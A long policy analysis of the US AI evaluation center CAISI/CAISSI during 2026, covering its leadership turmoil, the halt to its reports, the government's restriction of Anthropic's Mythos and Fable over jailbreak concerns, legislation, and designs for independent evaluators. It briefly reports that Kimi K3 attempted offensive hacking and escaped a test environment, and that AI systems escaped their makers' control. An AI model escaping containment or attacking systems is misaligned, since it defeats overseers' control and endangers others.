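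Sponsors can also understate disagreements. AIPI's June report calls partisan differences "negligible" in a section heading and puts the widest gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls. But AIPI's published tables show gaps of 12 points on whether to focus on safety review and 17 points on whether to ban more powerful AI systems if the alternative was no regulation. The report's chart of party differences leaves out both questions. AIPI did publish the tables and the full question wording, so anyone can check its summary against them.

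Pollsters with less stake in the outcome got similar results, which suggests that the basic finding is sound. Gallup, Fox News and Annenberg all found majorities of both parties in favor of rules or more regulation. Pew, Annenberg and RAND used panels that recruit people or weight results to represent the whole country, whereas AIPI and Demand Progress used online volunteers, who may be more opinionated or just quicker to respond. The advocacy groups' polls are most useful for comparing questions within one survey, since any bias in the sample affects all the answers, and least reliable for the exact size of a majority.

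### A poll that names the US center

AIPI's June 2026 survey is a rare poll that asks about the US center, CAISI, by name. It gave respondents a brief description of CAISI's work, a warning that a future administration could weaken or eliminate the center, and then an argument for and an argument against authorizing it by law. Support for authorization was 67% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 57% among independents. Overall, 17% opposed it and 20% were not sure.

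The description named neither Biden nor Trump, so it gave people no partisan reason to like or dislike CAISI. It also let supporters of each party imagine the other one abolishing it. The result shows that the idea of a permanent testing office does not divide voters when a pollster describes it this way. It does not show how many of them already had an opinion of CAISI, or how they would react to hearing that a Democratic administration founded it or that a Republican one renamed it.

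Democrats were 11 points more likely to support giving CAISI a permanent legal basis than to support the testing government experts were already doing. Among Republicans, the difference was 1 point. This is consistent with Democrats wanting an evaluator that would outlast the current president, but the questions also differed in other ways, such as only one naming CAISI.

Most people have probably never heard of the center. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% of adults had heard of Claude, Anthropic's main product, and the center, a small office inside a standards agency, is far more obscure. In Annenberg's first wave, 78% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but a third could not say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating it. AIPI did not ask whether people recognized CAISI's name, whether they would believe its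 findings, or which party they thought it served. AIPI's survey also predates the center's second renaming in the autumn, so it cannot show whether voters noticed.

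## April to December 2026: dismissed leadership, halted publication and a second renaming

By the time AIPI's pollsters described CAISI to likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, the center had lost a director after four days in the job, and Trump administration officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results. By December it had a new name and no permanent director. Officials within the administration were competing to control AI testing, and some of them were also in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies the center tests. Conflict between Republicans and Democrats caused little of the disruption at the center.

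### Burns, Fall and the Anthropic connection

On February 27, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could prevent military vendors from working with it.

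In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He left within days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department selected another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI but corrected the story, in line with the department's position that he had never fully started.

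These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because only the Post's sources explained why the department changed its mind. Officials could reasonably have cited a conflict of interest in judging a recent employer's products, but that concern would have applied to OpenAI too, since CAISI tests both companies' models. The Post's account mentions only Anthropic. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still the center's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the Post is right, the White House removed a qualified director because of a dispute with a company he no longer worked for. That would be politicization, even though the dispute was not between Republicans and Democrats.

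Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He was not a campaign fundraiser, the type of nominee who lowered trust in Hollibaugh's experiment. Not all of the government was hostile to Anthropic, either. In April the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 organizations because it was so capable at hacking.

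In early May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, the group of companies and universities that had worked with the center since the Biden years. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, reflected expanded goals, including AI innovation and adoption.

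### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In it he takes credit for removing constraints that "the prior administration" had placed on AI developers. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some of the tasks he gave agencies resemble those in the Biden order he had canceled sixteen months earlier.

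The order sets up a voluntary process for models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
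4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

Trump also told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. CISA was to direct the defense of civilian agencies' computer systems and help hospitals, local utilities and others get better tools. The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

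The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. A year earlier, Lutnick had made CAISI the AI industry's primary contact in government for testing. The order did not cancel that role, but it gave developers another route into government, through agencies with far more power.

There were practical reasons to involve the NSA. It has hacking expertise that a small civilian office cannot match, and CAISI's mandate was to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so it had not strictly lost the classified tests. The order also did not cover biological and chemical risks. But the administration was giving new work to CISA after the agency had lost about a third of its staff. House Democrats had asked GAO to investigate whether CISA could still do its existing work, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation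 into impact of CISA staffing cuts*.

The Congressional Research Service found other gaps. Trump had not defined a covered frontier model or provided new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A major developer could also decline to take part.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

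The argument for secrecy was that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed public report which model to use and which safeguards fail. Britain's AI Security Institute also withholds findings that affect national security. The argument is strongest for unreleased models and weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed. It is weaker for general trends and test methods, which the British institute has continued to publish, and for Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

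The halt was only partial, so news reports that the center "stopped publishing" are too broad. NIST's list of the center's publications shows that it continued to report on Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 after its release in August. It later published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on how to run uplift studies, with public comments due by February 2027. The center did not publish assessments of the newest American models, and it had published few of these since its joint tests with Britain in late 2024.

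Results on propaganda and censorship also disappeared from the latest evaluations of Chinese models, according to a complaint by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Trump's own AI Action Plan had asked for those tests. National security does not obviously explain leaving out how often a Chinese model repeats its government's views, since the results would not help anyone build a weapon. An administration that wanted the center to produce propaganda against China would also have had little reason to drop them.

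The Pentagon also stopped publishing reports on its weapons tests that summer, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress made its weapons testing office responsible for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armored vehicle. Because that office has nothing to do with Biden's AI policy, the administration seems to have become less willing to publish critical test results in general. This makes it less likely that the administration singled out the AI center because of who founded it.

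### A Republican asks for the reports back

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt within three weeks. On June 26 Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He agreed with the administration's security aims, praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that the NSA and CAISI should work together and asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

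Budd's reasons were mostly about competition. He wrote that open findings help other researchers and testing organizations, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He described the center's staff as a trusted resource for leading American developers. The letter is milder than the headline of the Office of Senator Ted Budd's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), and leaves the administration plenty of room to keep results secret. Still, Budd, a Republican, was defending the center's public work against officials of a Republican administration, two years after Ted Cruz had called the same body radical.

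### Eighteen days in June

While Budd was preparing his letter, the government was taking its most forceful action yet against an AI company. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. This account of the order comes from a letter by five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026).

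Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

Officials' concern was technical, and testers can measure how easily a jailbreak works, how much harm it enables and whether rival models share the weakness. But the public heard more than one reason for the action. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that the White House had acted on suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Axios' *They screwed us* places a dispute about Chinese links a couple of weeks earlier and describes Amazon's warning as a new concern, so the Examiner may have combined two episodes.

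Officials also complained to Axios about Anthropic's behavior. One said that "everybody" had called the company a bad actor, and that officials who had wanted to give it a chance were now having doubts. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had failed to appreciate "ideological differences" and had at first refused to treat the jailbreak as a real issue. Someone close to Anthropic denied the claim about the jailbreak. Anthropic then enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", and Chris Krebs, the former CISA director Trump had fired, praised the expert. No tester can measure a company's attitude, but the person familiar with the administration's thinking said that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be the solution if no model can completely resist jailbreaks.

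CAISI had little say in the decision. Fall was reportedly briefed on the models' abilities, and his office seems to have tested them days before they went offline, but Transformer found that these tests had little effect. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Lutnick, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles among the people in charge of AI policy, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Bessent and Cairncross also disagreed. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

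Two facts support a more technical interpretation. First, Anthropic was not the only company affected, as OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after discussions with the administration. Second, the restrictions on Anthropic ended after the company introduced new safeguards. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

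If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government restricted the models. But NIST's list shows no report on these tests, so the public learned the evaluator's opinion only from the company being evaluated. If an evaluator can't publish its findings, it can't publicly correct a company that exaggerates its approval or an official who ignores it.

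Anthropic also said it had received explicit government approval to release Fable. If so, one part of the government had approved a model that another part soon restricted. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued during the dispute that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. More than half of adults told Verasight that they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. The companies followed the dispute closely and had reason to conclude that access to senior officials mattered more than CAISI's test results.

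### Fall resigns and Democrats write letters

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of the center. Khanna later wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. That description is well supported for Burns, but most reports say Fall resigned, and no public evidence shows that anyone forced him out.

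On August 3 the five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent their letter to Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and other senior officials. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns in June, but objected to a process they called opaque and ad hoc. They argued that customers might choose a Chinese model if they could not predict whether an American one would suddenly disappear, and said that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the restrictions.

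The senators asked nine sets of questions. They wanted to know what standards the government used to restrict a model, how a company could appeal, and what role CAISI, the NSA and other agencies played in the decision. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a danger that no safeguard could make acceptable. The government had created CAISI to make this kind of technical judgment.

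Khanna wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked why CAISI had lost two directors, removed documents about its agreements with companies and reportedly been unable to publish its assessments. He also asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He pointed out that the joint British and American evaluation had found Kimi K3's safeguards too weak to stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and that the model had since escaped from another organization's test environment.

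The Democrats' letters had much in common with Budd's. All the writers worried about China, and none wanted to abolish the center or accused its staff of bias. Democrats criticized the Republican administration more harshly, but they were asking it to carry out its own plan for the center. The center's immediate problem was that senior officials could ignore it, not that either party in Congress was turning against it.

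### An accord, a Force and another name

Agencies finished the framework for voluntary reviews of new models by August 1, as Trump had ordered. The White House would not say whether it would make the framework public. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Officials planned to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies, but companies that were not invited would have to decide whether to join the process without having seen it.

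In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Six developers joined the White House in what it called the Accord on Super Intelligence. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Force would carry out the accord. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could also allow industry leaders to set up their own body for safety and security standards.

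The administration did not explain how it would check whether companies kept their promises. Without an outside tester, a voluntary accord relies on the companies' own reports. CAISI was an obvious candidate for that role because it already had agreements with most of the leading developers and staff who knew how to test their models.

Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI therefore took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST lists essentially the same duties for the center that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

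This renaming was less of a judgment on the center than the 2025 one, which Lutnick had used to complain about censorship. The center got its 2026 name because of a rule for the whole executive branch, but that name ties it more closely to one president. A Democratic president could easily have kept "Standards and Innovation," but one who returned to the term "artificial intelligence" would now have to rename the center a third time, even if nobody objected to its work.

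Some people outside government defend the term on its merits. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explains why the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, adopted it in November. He uses "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways, and "artificial intelligence" for the broader category that also includes chess engines and spam filters. He recommends that future administrations make the same distinction for clarity.

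The government does not observe that distinction. The center's pages apply "SI" to everything it tests, including specialized models for chemistry and biology. Hammond also compares the change to "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico. The comparison suggests that the center's name could easily become a sign of political loyalty.

### Reporting to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and instead described the new Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science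 advisers.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* still describes the center as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. Raman is both NIST's director and the center's acting head, so he formally reports to himself.

Critics feared that the White House would politicize the center's work or soften its findings to please the technology industry. The fear is reasonable, because in June White House officials had already restricted what the center could publish. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders are less likely to notice a change when the center publishes fewer reports.

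Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports this. Britain's institute moved into the Cabinet Office in July, and four months later Burnham read parts of its letter aloud to a committee of Parliament. But the British institute has an official place in government, and it kept publishing after the move. The American center's arrangement is informal, so its staff have another set of people to satisfy who are not publicly responsible for what they ask.

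The expected benefits had not appeared by November. The center's yearly funding had not grown, and the White House's statement to the Associated Press was about other bodies. A real test would be whether the president asks Congress to increase the center's funding, or whether officials cite its findings when they next restrict a model.

The midterm elections on November 3 did not immediately change the center's position. The executive branch controls its director, reporting line and publication rules, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The bill to write the center into law will expire if it has not passed by then. The elections matter more for oversight. The Democrats who wrote in August were in the minority and could only ask for answers. Committee chairs in the new Congress will be able to hold hearings and demand documents about Burns, the missing reports and the White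 House's instructions. They can also use the yearly spending bills to require the center to publish.

### How much influence the center has left

The center's access to models has held up best. It has agreements with five leading American developers, and NIST says companies still work with it voluntarily to evaluate their most capable models before release. Companies kept cooperating through two renamings, three changes of leadership in 2026 and the government's dispute with Anthropic. Their cooperation could mean that they value the technical feedback, or that they think it unwise to refuse an administration that can take their products offline.

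The usual estimate that the center has one-eighth of the British institute's budget counts only the $10 million a year it gets from Congress. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from the government's technology fund. By that estimate, the British institute has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times the staff. The loan covers only two years, so the center could soon be back to $10 million a year.

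The staff are still widely respected. Transformer wrote in July that the center was thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But the Associated Press reported departures, and by the end of September none of the center's six teams was hiring. The teams cover the security of AI agents, tests in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, hacking, overall assessments of new models, and partnerships. A small office that doesn't replace the experienced people it loses will test fewer models, even with the same mandate.

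Transformer reported that the safety information OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable lists several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This probably understates the American center's work, since Anthropic said the center had tested the same models' safeguards. The center's findings may also be classified or delivered privately, in which case other companies, legislators and foreign governments cannot act on them.

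The center can also influence companies through federal purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI during the purchasing process. Companies that want government customers would have a commercial reason to do well on the center's tests. The center's guidance on statistics, monitoring and uplift studies could also shape how private laboratories test their models, whether or not those laboratories agree with the administration's politics.

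The chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October came from work that survived the political changes. FedScoop dates the partnership to February 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute and its staff were expecting mass dismissals. Scale kept the questions private. Its researchers expected models to refuse more often when a request carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The finding is useful for a government worried about chemical weapons, but the partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, and a private company announced the results.

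The biggest loss of influence is over decisions. By December, authority over advanced AI was spread across the government:

| Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of American and foreign models | CAISSI |
| Classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | The NSA's director |
| Coordinating repairs to software weaknesses | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury |
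| Restricting foreign access to a model | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Allowing an industry body to set safety standards | The director of national intelligence |

The center could still inform most of these decisions, and officials reportedly expected it to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, but none of the agencies has to follow its advice. Its strongest remaining claim to a role is in biological and chemical risks, because the June order covers only hacking. If a future model gave novices serious help with a biological weapon, the center might be the first part of the government to know, but it would then have to persuade the same officials who made the decisions about Anthropic in June.

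## Proposals to make a US evaluator outlast a change of party

On June 25, 2026, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write the center into law. About two weeks earlier, news had broken that officials had told the center to stop publishing reports. The committee had approved a similar bill in 2024, but by voice vote, which left no record of how each member voted.

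Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the 2024 version, told a hearing that he wanted to make the center's work permanent, MeriTalk reported. He later introduced the new bill, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on June 18. Its cosponsors are three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

### What Obernolte's bill would change

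The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The initials would go back to CAISI, but this would be the center's fourth name. According to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the director would have to:

- offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests, unless they are based in a "foreign adversary"
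- evaluate AI systems from both the United States and its adversaries, and compare their abilities
- help NIST develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them
- work on defenses against jailbreaks, tampering and theft of models

The committee added three subjects, all proposed by Democrats: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI that does AI research by itself.

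Some of these provisions would restore responsibilities the center lost in 2026. The center could run classified tests, which Trump's June order had given to other agencies. Its director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice what the center gets now, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, more than the British institute gets. Roll Call reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in his opening statement at the full committee markup that the figure should perhaps be higher than any of the proposed amendments would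 set. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person cap on experts the center could hire outside the usual civil service pay rules.

The provisions on leadership and publication are much weaker. The secretary would appoint the director, who would need relevant experience but would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. A secretary could still replace a director within days, as happened to Collin Burns. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The House Science Committee's record of the meeting shows no amendment on either point, although the halt to publication was already in the news.

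The center also could not release information that a company had supplied without the company's consent. A developer could argue that this covers the results of tests on a model it provided, which would let it block the publication of bad results. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company. Developers might cooperate more because they would have less reason to fear handing over evidence against themselves, but a bad result would also have fewer consequences.

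The section creating the center would expire five years after becoming law. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the section would lapse at the end of 2031, almost three years into the next president's term. The center could stay open after that, but it would again depend on the commerce secretary's goodwill. Of the five protections Lewis linked to longer survival, the bill offers only one, the statute itself.

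There has been no sign of a floor vote since June, and the bill expires with the current Congress in early January. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would act before then. But in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage*, her office also complains that Republicans voted down or blocked Democratic proposals on children, data centers and community colleges. The disputes at the meeting were about those subjects, not whether the center should exist.

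Two other texts could write the center into law. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which includes a section on the center. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a far more divisive idea, so the center could get drawn into that dispute. In July, House members introduced another part of the draft, on audits and transparency reports for leading developers, as a separate bill with support from both parties, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell are working together again on a bill about AI standards and evaluation tools, according to the U.S. Congress draft.

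Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. They could pass a stronger bill, but enacting it would require President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

### What the Supreme Court has left of independence

Congress used to shield expert bodies by letting presidents remove their leaders only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", a reason the law did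 not allow.

Slaughter sued and lost. On June 29, 2026, four days after the committee approved Obernolte's bill, the Court ruled 6–3 that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

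In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI evaluator founded in 2023 lacks.

A center that tests models by agreement and publishes the results might also argue that it doesn't use executive power. The Supreme Court declined to define that power fully, but said an agency uses it when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Its examples were writing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court, none of which such a center does. Chief Justice John Roberts also acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), though his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. Before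 the ruling, the Court had recognized an exception for expert bodies without much executive power, but that exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, so it may be gone too.

The president can therefore probably dismiss the people who run an evaluator if Congress lets it block the release of a model. Congress has a better chance of protecting them if the evaluator can only measure and report, but companies can then ignore its findings.

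The center's director is also a different kind of official from an FTC commissioner, because a department head appoints the director. The Court had twice let Congress limit the removal of certain officials appointed this way, and *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress still can. Obernolte could add such a limit to his bill, but nobody would know whether it was valid until a fired director sued and the courts ruled. By then the director might have been out of office for a year or more, as Slaughter was. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, who do the testing.

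The ruling also weakens the case for limiting how many of an agency's leaders may come from one party. Lewis linked such limits to longer agency survival, but in the period he studied, presidents could not freely dismiss members from the other party. Now a president can dismiss them and leave their seats empty. In September 2025, when the Court let Slaughter's dismissal stand while it considered the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

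Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a simple majority vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules may leave an agency slow to act, or unable to act at all. For an evaluator, that could be as bad as interference, since a president who wanted no findings could dismiss enough members to prevent a decision. Congress could avoid the problem by putting a testing body in the legislative branch, but a new majority could then close it, as one closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

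### Designs that rely less on the government

The traditional American way to keep experts independent of the president is an independent commission, whose several members decide by majority vote. Gadinis argues for a looser version of this idea in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), writing that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls. After *Slaughter*, a commission with real powers could come under White House control whatever its founding law said.

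Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh also argue that the Court's rulings will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. Their proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is that private auditors should therefore do the testing and the government should supervise the auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) describes a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for auditing firms and accredit those that met them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would choose the auditor for each job instead of leaving the choice to the company.

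That last step, neutral assignment, is the most useful part. When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor knows it can be dropped for finding too much. Neutral assignment lets an auditor report bad news without losing its next contract. It is unclear whether companies would opt in to a system that might assign them a strict auditor.

The same organization has proposed a National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department, funded by the government but run by an outside contractor. The laboratory could compete with industry for staff. Its scientists would not be federal employees, so a president could not fire them directly, but the department could end the contract.

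A third route is an independent regulator with industry input, which the Trump administration was weighing in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to a federal agency. By October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had permission to let AI companies set up a similar body. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by Elham Tabassi, the AI Safety Institute's first chief technology officer, argues that the success of such a body will depend on design choices made at the start.

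Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, uses the example of finance to warn that industry bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. These bodies also raise a constitutional question, which Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas examines in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). American courts have generally accepted private regulators when a government agency supervises them. But after *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the supervisors and so could still influence the private regulators.

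### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would combine private testing with legal duties. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a managed pace of development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some.

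A tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks sees only what the company hands over, and no law about the US center addresses this problem. A tester working inside the company could see how it trained the model and any warnings it ignored.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge has some force. Anthropic already follows parts of the plan, including a 14-day version of the limit on self-improvement, according to Parekh, and a law along these lines would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, and this government took two of them away from customers in June. A company seeking only protection from competitors might have proposed a plan with less risk to itself.

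Critics on the left share the suspicion but want the opposite remedy. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between bank regulators and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because banks listen to regulators only when the government can punish banks, and METR has no such backing. Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary arrangement, and the November plan answers part of the objection by calling for legislation.

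### Who could interfere with each design

Most of the proposals leave important details open, so several answers in this table are inferences from how similar bodies work.

| Design | Who can dismiss the head | Who can stop a report | Who can cut the money | Who can refuse access to a model | Who can change the mandate after an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The center today | Commerce secretary | Administration officials | Congress, or officials who spend less | Any developer | Commerce secretary |
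| Obernolte's bill | Commerce secretary | The director, under pressure from the secretary; perhaps the developer | Congress | Any developer | Congress, though officials decide which AI systems it covers |
| Independent commission | Probably the president, if it has real powers | A majority of its members | Congress | Nobody, if the law requires access | Congress; new members can shift its priorities |
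| Accredited auditors | Each firm's owners; probably the president or a department head for the clearinghouse | The auditor or the clearinghouse, depending on its rules | Companies that stop paying fees | Companies that do not opt in | Congress, and officials who set the accreditation standards |
| Industry body | Its board | Its board | Member companies | Companies that do not join | Its board and the supervising agency |
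| Amodei's plan | Each testing organization's board | The developer, unless the law requires disclosure | Whoever pays the testers | Nobody, if the law requires access | Congress |

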